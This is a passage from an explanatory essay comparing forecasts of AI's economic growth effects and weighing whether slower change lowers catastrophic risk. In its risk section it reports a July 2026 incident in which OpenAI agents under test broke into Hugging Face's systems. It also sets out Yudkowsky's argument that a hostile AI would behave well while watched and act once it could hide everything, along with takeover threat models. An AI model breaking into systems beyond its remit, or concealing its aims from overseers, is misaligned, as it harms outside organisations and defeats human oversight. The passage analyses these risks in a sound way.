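All of these reasons for expecting continuity depend on people having one body, sixteen waking hours a day, a life of about eighty years and a concern for status. Kurzweil expects technology to change most of that, and if it can, the past is no guide. A mind that ran ten times as fast would fit 160 hours of experience into those sixteen hours. A person who could edit their own desires might stop caring about status. Vinge points out that nobody knows what very old people would be like if their bodies and minds stayed young, because no such people have ever existed.

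Drugs can change daily life without anything as extreme as robots in the brain, which may never be feasible. The contraceptive pill and antibiotics are among the inventions that changed ordinary life most. Drugs such as semaglutide now reduce people's desire to eat, and one in eight American adults told the health research organisation KFF in 2024 that they had taken one. If AI finds safe drugs that reduce anger, loneliness or the need for sleep, habits that have lasted for centuries could change within a generation.

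Continuity in daily life also depends on people remaining in charge. Limited time and attention restrict what people can consume, but they wouldn't restrict what AI systems might build for their own purposes. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* expects that if a small group goes beyond the human level, most of humanity will "barely be aware" of it, since the group will still be unable to command physical power without everyone else. That is reassuring only while the group needs other people. If it stopped needing them, they could keep all their customs and still lose control of their surroundings, like villagers whose government floods their valley for a reservoir.

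## Growth forecasts from 0.1% to 30% a year, and the data that test them

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.1 percentage points a year to total growth of 30% a year or more. The next table starts with an income of $50,000 and ignores inflation.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Income after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the long-run American trend) | 35 years | $74,000 |
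| 2.1% (the trend plus 0.1 points) | 33 years | $76,000 |
| 5% | 14 years | $133,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | $9.5 million |

Hardly anyone would notice the difference between the first two rows. South Korea and China grew by more than 5% a year for decades, so historians know roughly what such growth is like, but no large economy has ever sustained 30%.

### The forecasts side by side

The best-known low forecast is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* by Acemoglu (2025), who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% and output by about 1% over a decade. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post named after the paper, points out that readers easily mistake these ten-year totals for annual rates. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would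 make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and become superintelligent soon afterwards. He thought economic growth could then reach 30% a year, or even several doublings a year. He acknowledged that regulation, resistance to robot factories and a preference for human nannies might slow this growth.

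Three other works examine whether such growth is possible:

- Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, concluded that growth above 30% was plausible this century if AI could replace human workers. He also thought stagnation was plausible.
- Epoch AI's 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weighed nine objections and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence was unwarranted, mainly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.
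- Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines work their way up. They compare a future in which machines can do everything within five years, one in which this takes twenty, and one in which it never happens.

Epoch AI followed its review with GATE (2025), a model in which investment in computing power and better software automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Epoch offers it as a way to explore assumptions, not as a forecast.

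| Forecast | Horizon | Growth | Tasks automated | Does AI speed up research? | Does it do physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2025 | 10 years | output up about 1% in total | 4.6% | no | no |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | to 2035 | output up 1.5% in total | part of office work | no | hardly |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 5 or 20 years to full automation | faster the sooner automation is complete | all | in one version | yes |
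| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | a few decades | above 20% a year before full automation | rises towards all | only through investment in AI | yes |
| Epoch AI's review, 2023 | this century | 30% a year is plausible | nearly all | yes | yes |
| Davidson, 2021 | to 2100 | 30% a year is plausible | nearly all | yes | yes |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | from about 2030 | 30% a year or more | all | yes | yes |

The forecasts differ mostly because they assume AI with different abilities. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues compared five published scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) and found that AI researchers anticipate artificial general intelligence while most economists don't. They add that the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models, such as GPT-4. Acemoglu estimates what AI of that kind will do in ten years, while Davidson asks what would happen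 if AI could do nearly everything by 2100, so their forecasts don't contradict each other.

### Acemoglu's estimate, one input at a time

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how improvements in one part of the economy affect the whole. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.1%. *AI Economics* (2026) breaks the estimate into four factors, and with Acemoglu's figures they are:

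1. AI could affect tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. In those tasks, AI saves 27% of the labour cost.
4. Labour makes up about 53% of total costs, so the total saving is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowers this to 0.53% because the experiments behind the third figure tested AI on tasks that are fairly easy to learn.

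The second factor is the weakest because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system. A language model can do many kinds of office work without one. The next table uses different inputs, which are only illustrations.

| Change | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI saves 50% of labour cost per task, not 27% | 1.2% |
| AI affects 50% of the economy, not 20% | 1.7% |
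| 80% of affected tasks are profitable to automate, not 23% | 2.3% |
| All three changes | 11% |

Each change alone gives a small gain, but together they multiply the gain by sixteen. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method to a range of published inputs and estimated between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68.

But no choice of inputs to this method gives explosive growth. Even if AI did all work for free, costs would fall by 53% and the same spending would buy 2.1 times as much, which is growth of about 8% a year if spread over ten years. This estimate is rough because the theorem is accurate only for small changes. The method leaves out the feedback loop that growth of 30% a year needs, in which extra output pays for more machines or research.

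*Contra Acemoglu on AI* therefore criticises Acemoglu for dismissing AI's effect on research in a single sentence. It argues that even a mild change, such as more research fields using large amounts of computing, could double productivity growth. If productivity grows by 1% a year, doubling that would add about 10% over a decade, fifteen times Acemoglu's total. Acemoglu thinks AI is unlikely to transform science on this scale within ten years. That was a reasonable guess about GPT-4, but it looks less reasonable after AI's mathematical results of 2026, although these have not visibly affected output yet.

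The estimate also holds AI's abilities fixed. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tried to measure how much those abilities matter by giving more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of thirteen language models or no AI. The participants did typical tasks from their jobs, which took about 25 minutes without help. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute in base pay, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8%. If that continued for ten years, a task would take 43% of the time it takes today. Merali put these results into Acemoglu's framework and got a productivity gain of about 20% over the decade, or 1.8% a year.

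Two of his other results suggest that the gain could be smaller. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the gain was much smaller and could have been due to chance, although participants had only a basic chatbot. Larger models produced better work by themselves, but people using them did not, apparently because they stopped once the work was good enough. A ten-year forecast based on about three years of models could also be too high or too low.

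### The condition in Nordhaus's model

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change, proposed a way to check such forecasts against national statistics. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of a paper he published in 2021, considers an economy with two inputs. One is labour, which grows slowly or not at all. The other is "information capital", meaning computers and software, which improves rapidly. Output then grows at the rate

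g = α(h + k) + (1 − α)n

Here h is how fast information capital improves, k is how fast its quantity grows, n is how fast labour grows, and α is capital's share of income.

If the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is above 1, α rises towards 1. Since output pays for new capital, k also rises, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero, and labour limits growth.

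Nordhaus ran an example in which labour is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though workers' share of income falls towards zero.

He also tested whether consumers readily switch to products that are getting cheaper, which would allow growth to rise up to the rate of the fastest-improving industry. American spending since 1929 on up to 90 kinds of goods and services suggests that they don't. Products whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, which reduced growth by about 0.1% a year.

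The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth in the example accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The model therefore has no intelligence explosion. It describes only steadily improving machines replacing labour, so a failed test of the model is weaker evidence against Good's forecast than against Kurzweil's.

### The six tests in 2017 and 2026

Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of them and adds other indicators. The last column below uses its July 2026 results.

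| Sign | What Nordhaus measured | His result | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | elasticity of substitution, 1948–2014 | close to 1: ambiguous | no reliable current estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | total factor productivity since 1890 | peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14: fails | no break from recent levels: still fails |
| Capital's share of income rises | all income except pay | up almost half a point a year since 2000: weak pass | still rising: weak pass |
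| Capital grows faster than output | ratio of capital to output since 1960 | falling slowly: fails | dropped as ambiguous |
| Information capital's share rises | share of all private capital | about 5% in 1960, 10% in 2012: weak pass | still rising: weak pass |
| Statistics miss fast productivity growth | productivity in industries that use computers, 1987–2014 | no general acceleration: fails | no regular data |

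Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which in his example happens when capital earns about 80% of income. He extended the trends in the two tests that passed weakly, estimated that this point was about a century away, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

The only verdict that has clearly changed is the one on the fourth test, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped because the ratio of capital to output could move either way. The ratio might rise at first, if capital built up before automation raised output much. Once machines did most of the work, though, each machine would probably produce more and more, and the ratio would fall. A falling ratio therefore shouldn't count against a singularity.

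The lab rates two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab compares the latest figures with 2010 levels, so a slow trend that began long before modern AI can be rated strong. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, about 2.4 of the twelve would be rated mild or strong by chance. Six were, but several of them overlap. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

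Workers' share of income in American business outside farming fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving capital with about 46%. If capital's share grew at the pace Nordhaus used, 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2097. That is close to the 2100 he expected, even with ten more years of data.

The evidence on computing is harder to interpret. Between 2000 and 2015, computers' price and their share of business capital both fell, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. Jones found the same pattern in payments for the use of computers. But information-processing equipment has since regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s. If its price was still falling, the elasticity is now above 1, as the singularity requires. If the share rose because chips were scarce and expensive, the elasticity is below 1. Companies are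 also buying much of this equipment in the hope of future income that may not come. The result of this test could be the next to change, but it hasn't changed yet.

### Productivity and growth so far

American output per hour grew by 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but it also grew by almost 3% a year during the dot-com boom. AI may not be the cause of the recent growth, because other changes raised average output per hour without making anyone more productive. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article reprinted in The Nightly, points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from less productive industries such as farming and construction, and that temporary employment fell sharply.

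AI may still have contributed something. Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and his colleagues asked American workers how much time AI saved them, and estimated in late 2025 that it could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT came out. If they are right, AI did about as much in three years as Acemoglu expected in ten. But workers can misjudge the time they save, and may not use it to produce more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls the evidence for the whole economy early and mixed. It estimates that Americans get benefits from generative AI worth $172 billion a year more than they pay for it, equal to about 0.6% of GDP.

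Kurzweil's economic forecast has done badly. In 2001 he argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that between 2002 and 2024 growth passed 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil answers that GDP leaves out free digital services. He values Americans' time on social media at over $1 trillion a year, which was about 5% of GDP. Spread over the fifteen years in which social media grew, that adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, about a fifth of the gap between 3.5% and the actual growth rate of about 2%.

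The Foundation for American Innovation quotes a bolder forecast from Elon Musk, who expects double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months (by about the middle of 2027) and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. The foundation fitted a simple statistical model to recent American growth. By that model, a single quarter at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside the normal range, but a quarter at 5% would not show that growth had sped up.

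### What economists and AI experts expect

Surveys give much lower figures than Musk or Aschenbrenner. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a few dozen professional forecasters every year how fast the American economy will grow over the next ten years. The median forecast in 2025 was about 2% a year, as usual. The question doesn't mention AI, but the forecasters presumably expect AI to keep growth on trend or to have little effect.

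*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, surveyed about 70 economists, about 50 people from AI companies and policy organisations, about 40 superforecasters and several hundred members of the public. Most respondents expected AI to improve substantially, but the median forecast for American growth around 2030 was about 2.5% a year in every group. Karger and colleagues then asked them to suppose that AI would surpass people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, the economists' median growth forecast for the middle of the century was only about one percentage point higher.

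That answer is hard to reconcile with the models in which machines do nearly everything. The economists may expect slow adoption and weak links to hold growth back for decades, or they may not have worked out what the assumption implies. A median also hides disagreement and small chances of extreme outcomes. Someone who gives a 90% chance to growth of 2.5% and a 10% chance to growth of 30% has a median forecast of 2.5% but an average of 5.3%.

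### Why quiet data prove little about later decades

The most serious objection to tests like Nordhaus's is that an explosion may not show up in national statistics until shortly before it happens. Suppose AI adds 0.01 percentage points to growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. After seven years it exceeds one point, which normal economic fluctuations could still hide, and after twelve it exceeds 30 points. About five doublings separate the first visible effect from explosive growth, so data that show no effect rule out an explosion for only about five years if the contribution doubles every year, or about fifty if it doubles every ten years.

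If the whole economy followed a smooth hyperbola, there would be more warning, because growth would reach 10% a year about ten years before the mathematical singularity. But AI might first have to cross a threshold, such as being able to do all of the research that improves it, and the statistics would not show how close that threshold was. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The pace of automation might therefore give earlier warning than GDP.

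Nordhaus gets dates of 2100 and later by assuming that slow trends will stay slow, which the singularity forecasters deny. His tests are good evidence that no explosion had begun by 2015, and the updated tests are good evidence that none had begun by the middle of 2026. Both are much weaker evidence about whether one will have begun by 2045.

The objection only partly applies to interest rates, because they depend on what people expect. Anyone who expected to be many times richer in ten years would have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so interest rates would be high. If savers expected growth of 10% a year for the next decade, standard theory would put interest rates after inflation at around 10% or more. The American government's ten-year rate after inflation was about 2% in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab considers this mild evidence, because the rate is high by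 recent standards but within the normal range. Investors can be wrong, but on the whole they are not lending as if they expected explosive growth within ten years.

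## Whether smaller change would mean smaller catastrophic risk

Many people who doubt the Singularity also doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. They reason that without an intelligence explosion, no AI system would get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, and societies would have time to notice problems and fix them. This is a good argument about some dangers, but others depend on different steps of the forecast, and slow economic change could make some of those worse.

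### What follows if there is no explosion

The best-known argument that AI could end human civilisation comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thorstad identifies three claims in it:

1. Self-improving AI will quickly become superintelligent, which will let a single project gain a decisive lead and impose its will on the world.
2. A very intelligent system can have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
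3. Systems with very different goals will still seek some of the same things, such as resources and power (the instrumental convergence thesis).

Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion weaken the first claim, because a small head start becomes a large advantage only if AI improves quickly. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's system is 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every four months, the leader's is 2.8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 67 million times as capable. Bostrom uses the term "fast take-off" for a rise to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

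Some writers, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2021, have argued that AI could pose an existential risk without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad welcomes these attempts but thinks they face extra difficulties. Slower progress gives rivals time to compete for power and people time to learn how AI behaves. Less powerful systems would have to rely on ordinary means such as hacking, money and social influence, which may not be enough to destroy humanity. He points out that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. If the danger is decades away, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that cause it, and a later, richer generation could do the work better.

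Thorstad's point about today's research has weakened since he published it in 2024, because companies now have agents that break into other organisations' computers, and researchers can study them. His comparison with nuclear weapons also sets a very high bar. An existential catastrophe means extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a disaster that killed a billion people might not count. He gives good reasons to think extinction less likely, but they don't rule out AI causing a disaster worse than any in history.

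### Resilience as a policy

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can stop capable systems from gaining too much power. They expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory.

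They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different because no measurement could settle it in advance. The distinction is useful, but it is a reason to do the research, as astronomers did with YR4, rather than to ignore the risk.

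They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from accidents and attacks, whatever their source. It includes early warning systems, duties to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They reject nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that too many people already know how to build it, and that a single leak could defeat the policy.

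Most of these measures would help under any forecast, except those that involve releasing models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release because it spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but they concede that it could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, which would work only if warning of the danger came early enough.

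One can support resilience without believing that AI is a normal technology. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy, and he includes superintelligence among the systems he considers.

In his conference slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." That optimism depends partly on leaving out military AI, as he and Kapoor do. Armed forces in a war might give a system power before it had proved reliable. He and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that evidence has already disproved some of these predictions, or soon will.

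### Harm during testing

An incident in July 2026 counts against another part of their argument, that the risks come mainly from using AI and not from developing it. While OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had entrusted the agents with anything, so gradual adoption offered no protection. American productivity statistics were still following their recent trend at the time, so AI can harm outside organisations before it transforms the economy.

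The damage was tiny compared with a catastrophe, and OpenAI responded by pausing some work and tightening its controls, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But society can learn from such failures only if it hears about them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that similar incidents could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose.

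### Why weak links may hasten harm

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's economic effects will be slow but still considers AI dangerous. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they agree that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They say the risk of misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, anyone has been able to get free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them to make software safer.

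They hope AI will help defenders in the same way, but they expect a difficult transition in which schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk. The slow adoption they describe is a reason to worry. A hospital that takes years to start using AI for diagnosis will probably also take years to replace insecure software, while a criminal can use a new model immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the American government has invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together.

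Jones reaches a similar conclusion from economics, arguing that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can stop everything that depends on it. The next table uses the earlier formula for combining tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a task that earns 2% of income. Its figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any real industry.

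| Amount of the task done | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2% |
| Half the usual amount | −2% |
| A tenth | −15% |
| A hundredth | −66% |
| None | −100% |

Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system. Perfect banking software would make the world only slightly richer, but shops and factories couldn't work normally for long if nobody could make payments. In the podcast *Our AI Future*, he adds the electric grid as another target.

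Such damage is usually temporary, and the table doesn't account for that. If output fell by 66% for a week, the loss would be about 1.3% of a year's output. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights, but most services recovered within days. A longer attack on many systems at once would be much worse, especially if people lost power and clean water.

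Jones's other example is an attack on a virology laboratory. If one of the laboratory's essential protections failed, a dangerous virus could escape and spread around the world. Unlike a new technology, it could spread without firms or governments deciding to adopt it, and the deaths it caused would be permanent.

But making a biological weapon takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, and failure at any of these steps can stop an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend controls on these steps, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles, so AI will probably increase the risk of cyberattacks sooner than the risk of biological ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* nevertheless calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk, although it describes Narayanan and Kapoor as probably closer to right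 than wrong about jobs.

### Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth

Yudkowsky doesn't expect economic growth to give any warning. In a 2021 written debate with Paul Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thinks the economy tends to stay on trend because regulation and habit hold back each new product, but a hostile AI wouldn't need regulatory approval to act.

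He also argues that such an AI would have a reason to hide. If it could conceal 95% of its actions, it would still expect people to notice, so it would behave well. Once it could conceal everything, it could act without being noticed. A small gain in ability would then cause a sudden change in behaviour, and its earlier good behaviour would have falsely reassured people.

Christiano expects more warning. He argued in a 2018 essay that slightly weaker AI would already have transformed the economy before very powerful AI arrived. He predicted that world output would double within four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. Chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, because their brains are much like ours but they achieve far less. Christiano argued in the essay that chimpanzees didn't evolve to be useful, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful, so its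 usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied in the 2021 debate that a small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's was still enough to produce people who can build nuclear power plants, so a small change to an AI might also bring a sudden jump in ability.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 4%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, while the economy grew much as usual. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view that capability can jump without earlier signs in the economy, but it is not evidence about whether a more capable AI would want to kill anyone.

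Growth statistics can neither support nor refute Yudkowsky's forecast, because decades of 2% growth would fit it about as well as they would fit a sceptic's. Weak links in the economy and slow adoption don't count against it either. Evidence about scientific discovery does count against it, because he expects the AI to invent something like molecular machines, which may take slow experiments to develop or be impossible. An AI could try to seize power by more ordinary means, but it would then face the difficulties Thorstad describes.

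Few experts are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but many take the danger seriously. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which about two-thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

### Which step each risk depends on

| Risk | Does it need a fast take-off? | Most important step | Effect of slow adoption |
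|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system takes over, as Bostrom describes | yes | self-improvement | little |
| Attacks on finance or power grids | no | machine intelligence, mainly in software | may leave defenders behind |
| Engineered disease | no | discovery in biology | may delay defences |
| Gradual loss of human influence | no | adoption | delays the loss |
| Environmental damage from explosive growth | no, but it needs very fast economic growth | economic output | reduces the damage |

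People could gradually lose influence, without any AI system seizing power, if firms and governments handed more and more decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better. Strikes by workers and pressure from taxpayers are effective partly because others need their labour and money, and both groups would lose some of that leverage if machines replaced them. Weak links reduce this risk, because people who do essential work that machines can't do keep their bargaining power.

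Narayanan and Kapoor take gradual harms such as inequality and the erosion of democracy seriously but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect firms to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable. They also acknowledge that when a person has to approve every decision, the approval often becomes a formality, or the firm loses to competitors that skip it. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits, but these help only if someone chooses to use them.

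A smaller economic change would most directly reduce the risk of environmental damage. O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment because economic activity is hard to separate from its use of energy and materials. More efficient factories wouldn't necessarily help, since firms often respond to lower costs by producing more. An extra 1% of output over ten years would do far less damage than explosive growth.

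### Smaller benefits and the same risk

Jones estimates how much society should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe without assuming that AI raises growth. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over twenty years, that comes to about 5% of American GDP each year. He notes that the calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, and suggests that even $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, would be easy to justify.

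The 1% is the weakest part of this estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They are right that the figure is a guess, but the same problem applies to any claim that the risk is close to zero.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when the extra growth from AI is worth the risk to human existence. The same risk is harder to justify if the benefits are small. Suppose AI raises an income of $50,000 by 1%, or $500 a year. By Jones's figures, that gain would take 200 years to make up for a 1% risk of death. If AI doubled the income instead, it would take two years.
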